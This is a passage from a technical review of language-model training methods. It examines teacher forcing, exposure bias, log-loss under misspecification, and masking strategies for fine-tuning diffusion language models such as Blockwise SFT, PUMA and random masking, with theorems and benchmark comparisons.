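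In practice, scheduled sampling often helped. *Show and Tell* (2016), which describes an entry to an image-captioning competition, reports gains of up to 1.5 BLEU-4 points. Huszár guesses that training stopped before it converged and that some luck was involved. The input probably also matters. In Bengio and colleagues' speech task, training entirely on the model's own labels beat teacher forcing. The audio largely determines each label there, so the reference label stays correct whatever the model wrote before it. The same training did very badly in captioning, where the next word depends heavily on the previous ones. This is roughly what Huszár's analysis predicts, although the near-random words an untrained model produces may also have contributed to the poor captioning result.

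Scheduled sampling never caught on for large models, which *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) attributes to the computation it requires. The inconsistency of its objective would be a good reason to avoid it even if it required no extra computation. But that inconsistency comes from keeping the target fixed, not from having the model's own words in the context. The objection doesn't apply to on-policy distillation, because a good teacher model gives "angeles" a high probability after "los" whatever word comes next in the reference.

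### When no available model is exactly right

Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is the true source of the text. Usually none of them is, which statisticians call misspecification. A small student can't represent everything its teacher does, and even a large model only approximates human writing.

The two city names show what can go wrong. Suppose a model can't see its first word when it writes the second. Trained on perfectly correct contexts, the best it can do for likelihood is to give all four combinations a probability of one quarter, so half of its output is mismatched. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

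$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the data distribution and $Q$ the model's. This is large when the model gives little probability to something in the data, and it says little about nonsense that the model adds. Huszár blames the poor quality of generated samples on this, and not on the difference between training and inference contexts. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ would have the opposite effect: the same limited model would write "new york" every time, always correct and never mentioning Los Angeles.

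*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem can get worse with length. If the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the source, log-loss may select one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant limit, where $H$ is the length in tokens. For 1,000-token responses, if the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, the selected candidate's could be around 0.1.

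In their construction, with round numbers, every prompt has one correct response, 100 tokens long, and there are only two candidates. Candidate A is perfect except on one in 10,000 prompts, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. Candidate B is perfect on those rare prompts, but on another 2% of prompts it gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time and then writes the rest correctly.

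| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-loss per response | 0.023 | 0.0045 |
| Responses with an error | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Log-loss selects B, although B makes errors 40 times as often as A. A's loss on a rare prompt is summed over 100 tokens and reaches 230, which is large enough to outweigh the prompt's rarity. With 1,000-token responses, that loss would be ten times larger, and log-loss would still select B even if B's weakness covered 20% of prompts.

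An early error doesn't make later errors more likely in either candidate. B returns to the correct text immediately after its bad first token, and A's chance of an error on a rare prompt is the same whatever it wrote before. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a model whose tokens don't depend on each other. Even with unlimited data, maximizing likelihood gives an error larger than the best model's by a factor of order $H$. This growth with length would look like exposure bias in an experiment, but training the model on its own prefixes couldn't fix it.

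The reference text contains enough information to avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method called the ρ-estimator gets within a constant factor of the best candidate at any length. It compares candidates by the ratio $r$ of the probabilities they give to a whole sequence, and passes that ratio through

$$\tau(r)=\frac{\sqrt{1/r}-1}{\sqrt{1/r}+1},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. One rare sequence can therefore count for only so much. In the example, B gains at most 0.0001 on the rare prompts and loses about 0.0011 on the 2%, so the ρ-estimator selects A. Unfortunately, it has to search for a model that does well against every rival at once, which is impractical for a neural network.

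Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on methods that need less computation. Any learner that fits its model one position at a time can end up worse than the best candidate by a factor of order $H$, whatever loss it uses and however much data it has. The theorem covers some on-policy methods too, such as Forward, an older relative of DAgger that trains each step on the states its own earlier steps produced. However, the theorem is about models with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer. The best candidate in the proof also has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$, so even $H$ times that is negligible for a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether on-policy methods that don't fit one position at a time can do better.

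Jiang and colleagues have since found an efficient method that reduces the factor to order $\sqrt H$, or about 32 instead of 1,000 for a 1,000-token response. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they also prove that no efficient method that returns a model from the same class can do better in general. Both results are for very simple models with a two-token vocabulary and fixed features.

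Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, object that the growth with length comes from the choice of error measure. Measured by KL divergence over whole sequences, the model that log-loss selects is nearly as good as the best candidate at any length. Length affects only the error due to limited data, which more data can reduce. This is correct but nearly true by definition, since log-loss minimises KL divergence. B is the better model by that measure, but a user who sees one response at a time would disagree, and Hellinger distance is closer to the user's view. In Jiang and colleagues' example, even the best candidate's KL divergence stays above a fixed constant as the length grows, so a guarantee of coming close to it is weak.

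These results show that critics of teacher forcing are right that log-loss on correct text can produce a model whose output gets worse with length, even with unlimited data. Every real model is misspecified to some degree, so this can't be dismissed as a curiosity. But the defenders are right that the correct contexts needn't be the cause. The ρ-estimator uses only reference text and avoids the problem, while Forward trains on the learner's own states and doesn't. Training on the model's own output is therefore neither necessary nor, by itself, sufficient to remove this kind of error. The barrier doesn't apply to rewarding the whole output, as MIXER does, but that approach needs a reward worth optimising.

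### Does accuracy have to decay as (1−e)ⁿ?

A more sweeping argument holds that no autoregressive model can be reliable over long outputs. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, a response of $n$ tokens (here $n$ counts tokens, not training sequences) is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At $e=1\%$ that is 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They reply that errors are neither equally likely at every token nor independent, and propose

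$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of "key" tokens that depend on distant context. The rest are easy to predict from nearby text, and their error rate $e_{\text{non}}$ falls towards zero as the context grows.

Exposure bias can't change the chance of a flawless response, because it acts only after the first error. Let $e_t$ be the chance that token $t$ is wrong when everything before it is right. By the chain rule, the chance of a flawless response is exactly the product of the $(1-e_t)$, however strongly later errors depend on earlier ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches an illustrative model, with no values fitted to data, in which earlier errors raise the failure rate at step $t$ to about $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. Here $\bar q$ is the failure rate after correct steps and $c$ is the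 strength of the effect. Later steps get steadily worse in this model, but the chance that none of the $n$ steps fails is still $(1-\bar q)^n$.

Unequal error rates alone don't make a flawless response more likely either. For a given average rate, the chance of a flawless response is highest when every token has the same rate. If 1,000 tokens have an average error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.0043% when the rates are equal and 0.0025% when only 90 of the tokens can be wrong and those 90 share the risk equally.

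Arbuzov and colleagues' conclusion depends on the assumption that the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the response length, $n$. But their main evidence is that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and a fixed share means that $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors elsewhere, a 1,000-token response would have 90 key tokens and be flawless 40% of the time, while a 10,000-token response would have 900 and be flawless 0.01% of the time. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted the model to data, and that nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

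A better reply is that the error rate per token, $e$, can fall as training responses get longer. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, training limits the chance that a response contains any mistake, so a model trained on longer responses must have a lower $e$. This argument doesn't cover a model trained on short responses that then has to write long ones.

An error also doesn't have to ruin the whole output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it is within a set distance of the reference. For code, that distance could be the number of failed tests. If a model had an error rate of 1% per token but repaired 95% of its errors before they did any damage, 61% of its 1,000-token responses would be free of damaging errors, compared with 0.004% if it repaired none. Researchers can study how often real models repair their errors by replacing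 the prefix that a model has to continue.

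## Diffusion language models: match the decoder's mask or train on many masks

The disputes over teacher forcing are about wrong tokens. For a diffusion language model that writes block by block, training and inference also differ in which future tokens are visible, even if the model makes no mistakes. In principle this mismatch should be easy to fix, because the trainer knows beforehand which positions the decoder (the procedure that turns the model's predictions into text) will leave visible.

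Sun and colleagues recommend hiding exactly what the decoder hides during training, while Jain recommends training on a wide range of prefix and block lengths so that one model works with any decoder.

### Training on the decoder's mask

One step of Sun and colleagues' method, Blockwise SFT, goes as follows:

1. Cut the reference response into blocks of $B$ tokens and pick one at random. This is the active block.
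2. Draw a mask rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Leave the prompt and all earlier blocks visible.
4. Hide each token of the active block with probability $t$, and hide every token after the block.
5. Compute the loss on the active block only.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c,x,a,t,\tilde{x}}\left[\omega_t\sum_{i\in \mathcal{I}_a} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{x}_i=\square]\,\log p_\theta(x_i\mid c,\tilde{x})\right],$$

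where $a$ is the active block, $\mathcal{I}_a$ is the set of its positions, $\tilde{x}$ is the response with its masks, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on the mask rate. If the second block of the arithmetic example is active, the model trains on the same kind of half-filled line that the decoder will give it. With the final answer hidden, it can't copy the result and has to take the 2 from the prompt and subtract.

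With suitable weights, this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of each block given the correct blocks before it, so Blockwise SFT is teacher forcing with blocks in place of tokens. If each block is one token, the model trains on the same contexts as in ordinary autoregressive SFT, and if one block covers the whole response, the method becomes random masking.

The method changes only the mask, but it uses compute inefficiently. In Sun and colleagues' example, the prompt has 32 tokens, the response has 96, and each block has 32. Every pass processes the whole sequence, but only a third of the response can contribute to the loss, so covering the same number of target tokens takes three times as many passes. Block diffusion models can avoid this inefficiency. In Jain's setup, the input contains two copies of the text, one masked and one clean. Each masked block attends to itself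 and to the clean copies of earlier blocks, so a single pass of twice the length trains every block.

*LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes SFT on the same contexts (the prompt, the clean earlier blocks and the current masked block) for models with up to 100 billion parameters. Its developers mask each example twice, with the second mask the inverse of the first, so that every token is a target once. They also keep the mask rate within a band, because rates near 0 make the task trivial and rates near 1 give noisy gradients that teach the model little. This limit on the mask rate differs from decoding, where every block starts fully masked.

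The range of mask rates used in training can matter particularly when the model has to generate text. *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning LLaDA with mask rates only between 0.45 and 0.55. Compared with a model trained on all rates, it did better on multiple-choice tests, where it only has to score the given answers, but worse on maths problems, where it has to write a solution from scratch.

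### How far random masks can pull the gradient

Sun and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to avoid random masking. Take one training example, one active block $a$ and a fixed mask rate $t$, and suppose that $n$ response tokens come before the block and $m$ come after it. Their theorem is

$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell^{\text{rand}}\big]-\nabla_\theta \ell^{\star}\Big\|\;\le\; L_{\text{pre}}\big(1-(1-t)^{n}\big)+L_{\text{suf}}\big(1-t^{m}\big).$$

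On the left, $\ell^{\star}$ is the loss on the block when the $n$ earlier tokens are all visible and the $m$ later ones are all hidden, as they are during decoding. $\ell^{\text{rand}}$ is the loss on the same block when random masks are applied across the whole response, and the expectation is an average over those masks. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. The left side, which Sun and colleagues call the gradient bias, is therefore the distance between the average gradient under random masking and the gradient under the decoder's own context.

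On the right, $L_{\text{pre}}$ is an assumed limit on how much masks in the prefix can change the gradient, and $L_{\text{suf}}$ is the corresponding limit for visible future tokens.

Random masking leaves all $n$ prefix tokens visible with probability $(1-t)^n$ and hides all $m$ future tokens with probability $t^m$. When both happen, the two gradients are identical. Masked prefix tokens move the gradient by at most $L_{\text{pre}}$, and visible future tokens move it by at most $L_{\text{suf}}$. Multiplying each limit by the probability that it applies and adding the results gives the bound.

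This supports Blockwise SFT less than it seems to, because it is an upper bound on the bias and would hold even if the bias were zero. The size of the bound depends on its two constants, which Sun and colleagues don't estimate.

The bound also stops growing almost immediately. Sun and colleagues write that the bias "grows with sequence length", but only the bound does, and not for long. With a mask rate of 0.3, the first bracket reaches 0.97 after ten prefix tokens and the second reaches 0.97 after three future tokens. From then on the bound is practically $L_{\text{pre}}+L_{\text{suf}}$, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. In actual training the rate is uniform, and averaging the bound over all rates gives

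$$L_{\text{pre}}\,\frac{n}{n+1}+L_{\text{suf}}\,\frac{m}{m+1},$$

which is at 80% of its ceiling with four tokens on each side and 97% with 32.

For the bound to keep growing with length, it would need a different assumption, such as that each masked prefix token can move the gradient by up to $L_{\text{pre}}$ and that these effects add up. The right side would then be $L_{\text{pre}}\,nt+L_{\text{suf}}\,m(1-t)$. But the printed bound holds only if $L_{\text{pre}}$ covers the combined effect of all the masks.

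Finally, $\ell^{\star}$ isn't quite the loss of a model in use, because all its visible tokens, including those inside the active block, come from the reference response. A method with no gradient bias, as Sun and colleagues define it, would still leave exposure bias unchanged. Yao points out that this is true even of LLaDA2.1, which was trained on text containing random wrong tokens.

### Random masks have the right target

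"Bias" suggests that random masking leads the model to the wrong place. For a flexible enough model, it doesn't. Kim, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training for the Worst*, prove this for a broad class of masking rules. Let $z$ be a partly masked text. Suppose that a rule turns a complete text $x$ into $z$ with probability $\alpha(z)$ if $x$ agrees with the visible tokens of $z$, and never otherwise. By Bayes' rule,

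$$p(x\mid z)\;\propto\;\alpha(z)\;\mathbf{1}[x\text{ agrees with }z]\;p_{\text{data}}(x).$$

Since $\alpha(z)$ is the same for every candidate $x$, it cancels, leaving the data distribution given the visible tokens. This distribution doesn't depend on how often the rule produces $z$, so the best prediction in each context is the same under random masking, Blockwise SFT and any other rule of this kind. At that optimum, both gradients that Sun and colleagues compare average to zero over the data, and so does the bias.

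Scheduled sampling has no such protection, because it pairs the reference's targets with words that the reference doesn't contain. Masks only remove information.

The rule must choose positions without using the tokens it hides. If it masked every digit and nothing else, each mask would reveal that the hidden token is a digit. Blockwise SFT meets this condition because it picks positions by their index. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fully Random Masking*, choose masks from attention scores that the model computes on the complete response, so their method doesn't meet it.

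The case for Blockwise SFT therefore has to rest on the limited capacity and training of real models. Learning to predict from prefixes with gaps or from visible answers may leave less of both for the predictions needed during decoding.

### Covering every configuration

Jain objects to training on a single block size because some decoders choose the length of each block as they go, and others slide a window along the text. *Diffusion In Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts in small blocks and then revises in large ones. A model trained only on small blocks did badly at the revision, and the remedy was to draw the block size at random during training.

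Jain gives this a general form, using the two numbers that describe a decoder's state: the prefix length $k$ and the window length $\ell$. For a text of $L$ tokens, the set of all such pairs, or configurations, is

$$\Omega=\{(k,\ell)\;:\;0\le k\le L-1,\;\;1\le \ell\le L-k\},$$

which has $L(L+1)/2$ members. The 14-token arithmetic response has 105. Decoding it in blocks of six uses three of them: $(0,6)$, $(6,6)$ and $(12,2)$.

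In Adaptive Block Diffusion, each training step draws a configuration from a distribution $\mu$, masks tokens at random inside the window and trains the model to restore them. If $R(\theta;k,\ell)$ is the average prediction error in one configuration, training minimises

$$R_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(k,\ell)\sim\mu}\big[R(\theta;k,\ell)\big].$$

Blockwise SFT with a fixed block size is the special case in which $\mu$ covers only a few configurations.

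Let $\nu$ be the distribution of configurations that a decoder produces. Jain's support condition, $\nu\ll\mu$, requires every configuration the decoder uses to have a nonzero probability in training. Jain states two theorems. The first is that the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise $R_\mu$ have the lowest possible error in almost every configuration that training covers. The second is that, if the support condition holds, $\theta^\star$ also has the lowest possible error under the decoder.

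The proof has a gap. Jain supposes that $\theta^\star$ is not the best available in some of the covered configurations. Its average error is then higher than the average of the best errors, each taken separately. According to Jain this contradicts the fact that $\theta^\star$ minimises the average. But it is only a contradiction if some single parameter setting achieves all of the best errors at once. Suppose there are two settings and two kinds of window:

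| | Error on short windows | Error on long windows | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Setting B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Training with equal weights selects B. A decoder that uses only short windows satisfies the support condition, but it would make half as many errors with A. If 90% of the training windows were short, the support would be the same, but A would average 1.3 errors and training would select it.

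The theorems therefore hold for a model that can fit every configuration at once, but not in general for a misspecified one. In Jain's own experiments, three training distributions covered the same block sizes, the powers of two from 1 to 128, and by the theorems should have produced equally good models. The model trained with more weight on small blocks had a perplexity of 24.8 at block size 1 and 33.7 at block size 128, while the model trained on all sizes equally often had 30.9 and 32.6. Limited training could explain some of this difference, but Jain accepts that weighting the block sizes creates a trade-off and lists it as a limitation.

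The weights are also easy to misjudge because longer blocks contain more tokens. If all eight sizes are equally likely, about half of the tokens in a long text fall in blocks of 128 and only 0.4% in blocks of one. Jain's preferred distribution halves the probability each time the size doubles, so every size gets about the same number of tokens.

A model may handle configurations that its training never covered, though Jain is right that training puts no constraint on them. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) reports tests of many combinations of training and decoding block sizes, in which a well-chosen training size transferred well to other sizes. Blocks that were too small gave the model too little context, and blocks that were too large corrupted too much of the text.

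### One draw in 630

In Jain's terms, random masking over the whole response is the single configuration $(0,L)$, so it fails the support condition for any blockwise decoder. But the network's input shows only which tokens are visible and which are hidden, not the configuration. Random masking at rate $t$ produces a given pattern of $v$ visible and $h$ hidden tokens with probability $(1-t)^v t^h$, which is positive for $0<t<1$. If the support condition is applied to patterns instead of configurations, random masking satisfies it for every decoder. If satisfying it this way were enough, Blockwise SFT and Adaptive Block Diffusion would be unnecessary.

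It isn't enough because some of these patterns are extremely rare. Suppose again that $n$ tokens come before the active block and $m$ after it. Averaged over a uniform mask rate, the chance that the prefix is complete and the future fully hidden is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^n\,t^m\,dt=\frac{n!\,m!}{(n+m+1)!}.$$

The formula follows from giving each token its own random number between 0 and 1 and hiding the token if its number is below $t$. The mask matches the decoder's only if $t$ is higher than the numbers of all $m$ future tokens and lower than those of all $n$ prefix tokens. All orderings of the $n+m+1$ numbers, including $t$, are equally likely, and $n!\,m!$ of the $(n+m+1)!$ orderings meet this condition.

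With four tokens on each side, the chance is $4!\,4!/9!$, or 1 in 630. The table gives other cases. The last three are the 32-token blocks of a 96-token response.

| Tokens before the block | Tokens after the block | Chance of the decoder's context |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 in 630 |
| 6 | 2 (second block of the arithmetic example) | 1 in 252 |
| 0 | 64 | 1 in 65 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 in 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 64 | 0 | 1 in 65 |

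No training run is long enough to show the model the middle block of a 96-token response as the decoder will.

The 1 in 65 for the last block also overstates how often random masking matches what the decoder sees. If random masking has left all 64 prefix tokens visible, the mask rate was almost certainly very low, about 1 in 66 on average, so hardly any of the block's tokens are masked. The decoder starts that block with the prefix visible and all 32 block tokens masked, a context that random masking produces about once in 3 × 10²⁷ draws.

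Jain is right that a context with zero probability in training gets no guarantee, and random masking does avoid zeros. But these figures also support Sun and colleagues' point that the decoder's contexts make up almost none of what random masking teaches. Let $\delta$ be the model's average error in training, measured as the KL divergence from the correct prediction. Errors can't be negative, so if one training context in 630 is the decoder's, the average error on the decoder's contexts can be as high as $630\,\delta$. If only one in 10²⁰ is, the bound is too large to be useful. Jain makes the same point in a remark on what happens when training rarely includes the configurations that the decoder uses.

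Models fine-tuned with random masks apparently generalise well to the gap-free prefixes they meet when decoding block by block, even though they almost never see such contexts in training. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned iLLaDA with random masks over sequences of 8,192 tokens, and it still solves 89% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test when it writes block by block. Deng and colleagues gave a random-masking baseline 35 different masks per example, which is still far too few to make such contexts likely. Blockwise SFT beat this baseline by only half a percentage point on average across five maths and coding tests with the 7-billion-parameter model Dream.

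On some tasks, generalisation can't be expected. Kim and colleagues analyse texts in which the last token depends on all $d$ of the others, as the remainder of a sum does, so a context missing any of them carries no information about it. They prove that the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with $d$ under random masking, but only linearly when training reveals the $d$ tokens first. The exponential growth seems to depend on a fixed mask rate. With a uniform rate, the useful pattern (all $d$ tokens visible and the last one hidden) comes up once in $(d+1)(d+2)$ draws, or 992 for $d=30$, which is inefficient but feasible. Even with a uniform rate, the chance shrinks exponentially when a long visible prefix has to coincide with a long hidden future, as in the middle block above.

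### When the decoder fills in tokens in a bad order

Blockwise SFT matches the decoder only outside the active block. Inside the block, it still masks tokens at random, whereas the decoder fills in the most confident predictions first. Kim and colleagues' method, PUMA, removes this mismatch too. It starts from a fully masked response, has the model predict every token, reveals the correct tokens at the positions where the model is most confident, and repeats. Each stage is a training context. The choice of positions depends only on what is already visible, so the optimum stays the same. In a fine-tuning test on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, PUMA raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by about ten percentage points, while random masking never gained more than three.

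But PUMA trains the model to follow the decoder's order even when that order is bad. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) demonstrates this with 32-digit addition. When the two digits in a column add up to nine, a carry from the right passes through to the next column on the left. The digit just beyond a long run of such columns therefore depends on a carry from many places away. Filling in the digits from right to left makes this easy, because the model can tell from each new digit whether there is a carry. A confidence-based decoder often fills in the far digit too early, with a guess based on its own column.

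Kim and No trained small models on the same additions with random masks and with PUMA. On sums with at least 28 such columns in a row, the model trained with random masks made errors in 0.8% of cases when decoding by confidence, and the PUMA model in 9.2%. Both models got every sum right when they filled in the digits from right to left. The PUMA model had learned the arithmetic, but in 33% of cases it filled in the digit at the end of the run before any of the digits in it, compared with 0.2% for the other model. PUMA also did worse on mazes with long corridors and on nested calculations, but better on Sudoku, where the cells the model is most confident about are good ones to fill in first. On the additions with long runs, LLaDA, which was trained on random masks, got 8.5% of the sums wrong when decoding by confidence and none wrong when decoding from right to left.

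Kim and No conclude that developers should keep random masks for pretraining and work on better decoding orders, because random masks train the model on every order, including better ones than today's decoder uses. Their argument against matching the decoder's mask applies less to Blockwise SFT, which uses a fixed order of blocks but leaves the masks inside each block random. With PUMA, the model's own confidence determines which contexts it trains on, so training can reinforce its mistakes.

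Matching the contexts may also fail to help because the decoder fills in several tokens at once. If a model that has learned the two city names perfectly fills in both words in one step, it draws them independently, and half of its output is mismatched. No choice of training masks can prevent this, because the model's prediction for each word is already correct. Sun and colleagues list a lack of coordination within blocks among the faults of random masking, but the Blockwise SFT loss is still a sum over separate tokens.

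In *Train the Sampler You Run*, Najafgholizadeh (2026) tested how much this matters on a model with 110 million parameters and blocks of 16 tokens. One version received extra training on the kinds of partly filled blocks that a four-step decoder passes through, with the usual loss on each token. It wrote worse text than the original model when the decoder took 8 or 16 steps per block. Najafgholizadeh's alternative loss is based on the probability that the whole decoding process gives to the reference block, averaged over the random orders in which the decoder might fill in the tokens. This loss can reward a model for committing early to one option, such as "new", so that the tokens it fills in together afterwards are nearly certain. With the same amount of extra compute, the model trained with this loss wrote better text than the original at every setting from 2 to 16 steps per block.

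## Does it harm a diffusion model to see future tokens in fine-tuning?

In theory, random masking teaches a model the right predictions but almost never trains it on the contexts it sees when generating text block by block. Experiments on whether this matters have mixed results. Hiding future tokens during fine-tuning has beaten random masking in several small runs on maths problems, sometimes by a wide margin. But only one set of experiments varies the visibility of future tokens while keeping everything else the same, and its scores are hard to interpret.

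### The Blockwise SFT experiments

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a version of LLaDA already trained to follow instructions, on MetaMathQA, a set of maths questions with worked solutions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They tested on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems.

Blockwise SFT computes its loss on only one block per pass, which makes a fair comparison awkward. In the equal-compute comparison, both methods make the same number of updates on inputs of the same size, so random masking can learn from more tokens. In the equal-token comparison, both learn from the same number of tokens, so Blockwise SFT needs more passes. Each comparison handicaps one of the methods, and Blockwise SFT won both. These are the equal-compute results, in percent:

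| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 62.1 | 31.7 |
| SFT with random masks | 67.7 | 29.6 |
| Blockwise SFT | 76.0 | 34.2 |

Random masking made the model worse on MATH. None of the four other diffusion training methods that Sun and colleagues tried scored above 70.8 on GSM8K or 32.6 on MATH. In the equal-token comparison, Blockwise SFT kept its gains over three rounds of training on the same data. The random-masking model got steadily worse on MATH, and on GSM8K it gained slightly in the first round and then declined.

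Sun and colleagues also cite a lower final training loss, 0.24 against 0.36, as a sign of more effective learning, but the comparison doesn't show this because the two losses average over different contexts and so measure performance on different tasks.

Their experiment with block sizes is more informative. They trained models with blocks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens and had each model write in blocks of all four sizes. On both tests, accuracy was highest when the training and decoding sizes matched and fell as the gap between them grew, though small mismatches reduced it only slightly.

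*Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger penalty for a different kind of model, SDAR, which has 4 billion parameters, trains on blocks of four tokens and uses an attention pattern that hides all later blocks. When SDAR generated text in blocks of eight instead, its score fell from 67.4% to 60.2% on MATH-500 and from 88.9% to 83.0% on GSM8K. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning with blocks of eight, its scores rose to 67.7% and 88.7%.

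### Gaps in the prefix or visible future tokens?

Unlike decoding, random masking hides some of the prefix and leaves some future tokens visible. Sun and colleagues tested these differences separately by adding each to Blockwise SFT, using blocks of eight tokens. Hiding more of the prefix during training lowered accuracy gradually, with the steepest drop when they hid all of it. Leaving future tokens visible did more damage. Accuracy fell sharply, and with the whole rest of the response visible, Blockwise SFT did no better than random masking.

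Sun and colleagues suggest that gaps in the prefix often do little harm because training often selects the first block, which has no prefix. That may be true of large blocks, but a 96-token response has 12 blocks of eight tokens, so training selects the first only about once in 12 draws. A likelier reason is that most of the missing content can usually be inferred from the surrounding text.

The visible-future result also shows that concentrating the loss on one block at a time can't by itself explain the gains from Blockwise SFT. In this experiment, the loss was still computed on a single block after a complete prefix, but the advantage was gone.

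This doesn't show why hiding the future helps. Sun and colleagues think that a model that can see later text learns to extract answers from it instead of working them out, as it could in the arithmetic example by copying the final 10. But Blockwise SFT also fills the future with masks in every training example, so it may help by teaching the model to ignore them. When LLaDA writes a block, a long run of masks follows it, and *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that adding masks to the context lowers accuracy. Fine-tuning designed to make the model insensitive to the number of masks removed only 38–49% of that accuracy loss. If Blockwise SFT does help in this way, future tokens are harmful only because they take the place of masks that the model needs to get used to.

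### A 128-token limit

The untuned model's 62.1% on GSM8K is surprisingly low, since the same model scored 76.3% in *See Every Block Once* (2026) and 82.5% in tests by Wang and colleagues. The most obvious difference from Wang and colleagues' tests is the response limit. They allowed up to 1,024 tokens and saw no responses cut off, whereas Sun and colleagues allowed only 128. A worked solution can easily exceed 128 tokens, and a response that stops before the answer scores zero.

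If many of the untuned model's responses were cut off by the length limit, a method could gain a lot on this test just by teaching the model to be brief. Training with future tokens hidden might well teach this better than random masking, which often lets the model see where the reference response ends. In use, the model has to decide for itself when to stop. Seeing future tokens would still do harm in this case, but by affecting response length rather than reasoning, and the harm might disappear with a longer limit. Even after Blockwise SFT, the model scores 76.0%, which is about what the untuned model scores elsewhere.

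For MATH, Sun and colleagues report counting a response as correct only if the full output exactly matched the reference answer, without extracting the answer from the working. But their prompt asks the model to think step by step, and any working would make a response wrong under that rule. A score of around 30% suggests either that the models often wrote only the answer or that the real procedure was different. The differences between methods are also modest, with the 4.6-point gap between Blockwise SFT and random masking equal to 23 problems out of 500.

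All of this is for one base model and one training set, so replications matter more than usual.

### Tests on other models

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Dream, which, like LLaDA, can attend to the whole response. They trained it on a larger model's solutions to 2,000 maths problems and compared three ways of choosing the masks. The first was ordinary random masking. In the second, semi-autoregressive training, the model saw a complete prefix and learned each block of 16 tokens in turn, as in Blockwise SFT. In the third, trajectory-aligned training, they first let Dream work through each solution, picking the two tokens it was most confident in at each step, and then trained it to predict the tokens in that order, 16 at a time.

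| Training method | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens processed | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one mask per solution | 39.6% | 1.1 million | 0.6 million |
| Random, 35 masks per solution | 45.1% | 39.2 million | 20.0 million |
| Semi-autoregressive | 52.6% | 39.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Semi-autoregressive, two masks per block | 53.4% | 78.4 million | 1.1 million |
| Trajectory-aligned | 54.4% | 39.2 million | 1.1 million |

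With the same compute, semi-autoregressive training beat random masking by 7.5 points while learning from about a thirtieth as many tokens. After Sun and colleagues' results, this is the best evidence that random masking is inefficient when the training set is small. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing future tokens, because random masking also leaves gaps in the prefix.

Dream's preferred order doesn't have to run from left to right, so trajectory-aligned training can show it later tokens, provided the model would already have been confident enough to fill them in. This scored 1.8 points higher than hiding future tokens. That lead is only nine problems, too few to rank the two methods, but the result suggests that the harm depends on which future tokens the model sees. SDAR can't see later blocks under any method, so trajectory-aligned training had little left to gain. It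 scored 71.3%, compared with 70.0–70.4% for semi-autoregressive training.

The half-point average gain that Deng and colleagues found for Blockwise SFT on Dream hides large differences between tests. Blockwise SFT won on the two tests that Sun and colleagues had used and was barely ahead on LiveCodeBench, but it lost on the other two:

| | Random masks | Blockwise SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 86.0 |
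| MATH-500 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Minerva (maths) | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| LiveBench (coding) | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 11.5 | 11.8 |

On LLaDA-8B, the model that Sun and colleagues used, the two methods scored almost the same, about 82% on GSM8K and 38% on MATH-500. But the model had scored 81.5% and 38.3% before this training, so neither method improved it much, and we can't conclude much from the tie about which is better.

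A September 2026 study looked for other causes. Mualem, Pastor-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Language Models with Context Selection and Target Weighting*, fine-tuned three models on 1,000 long worked solutions and repeated each run with three random seeds. They didn't include Blockwise SFT, but they did compare random masking with several newer methods that all leave future tokens visible. The MATH-500 scores include these:

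| | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 36.1 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Random masks | 36.2 | 32.6 | 30.6 |
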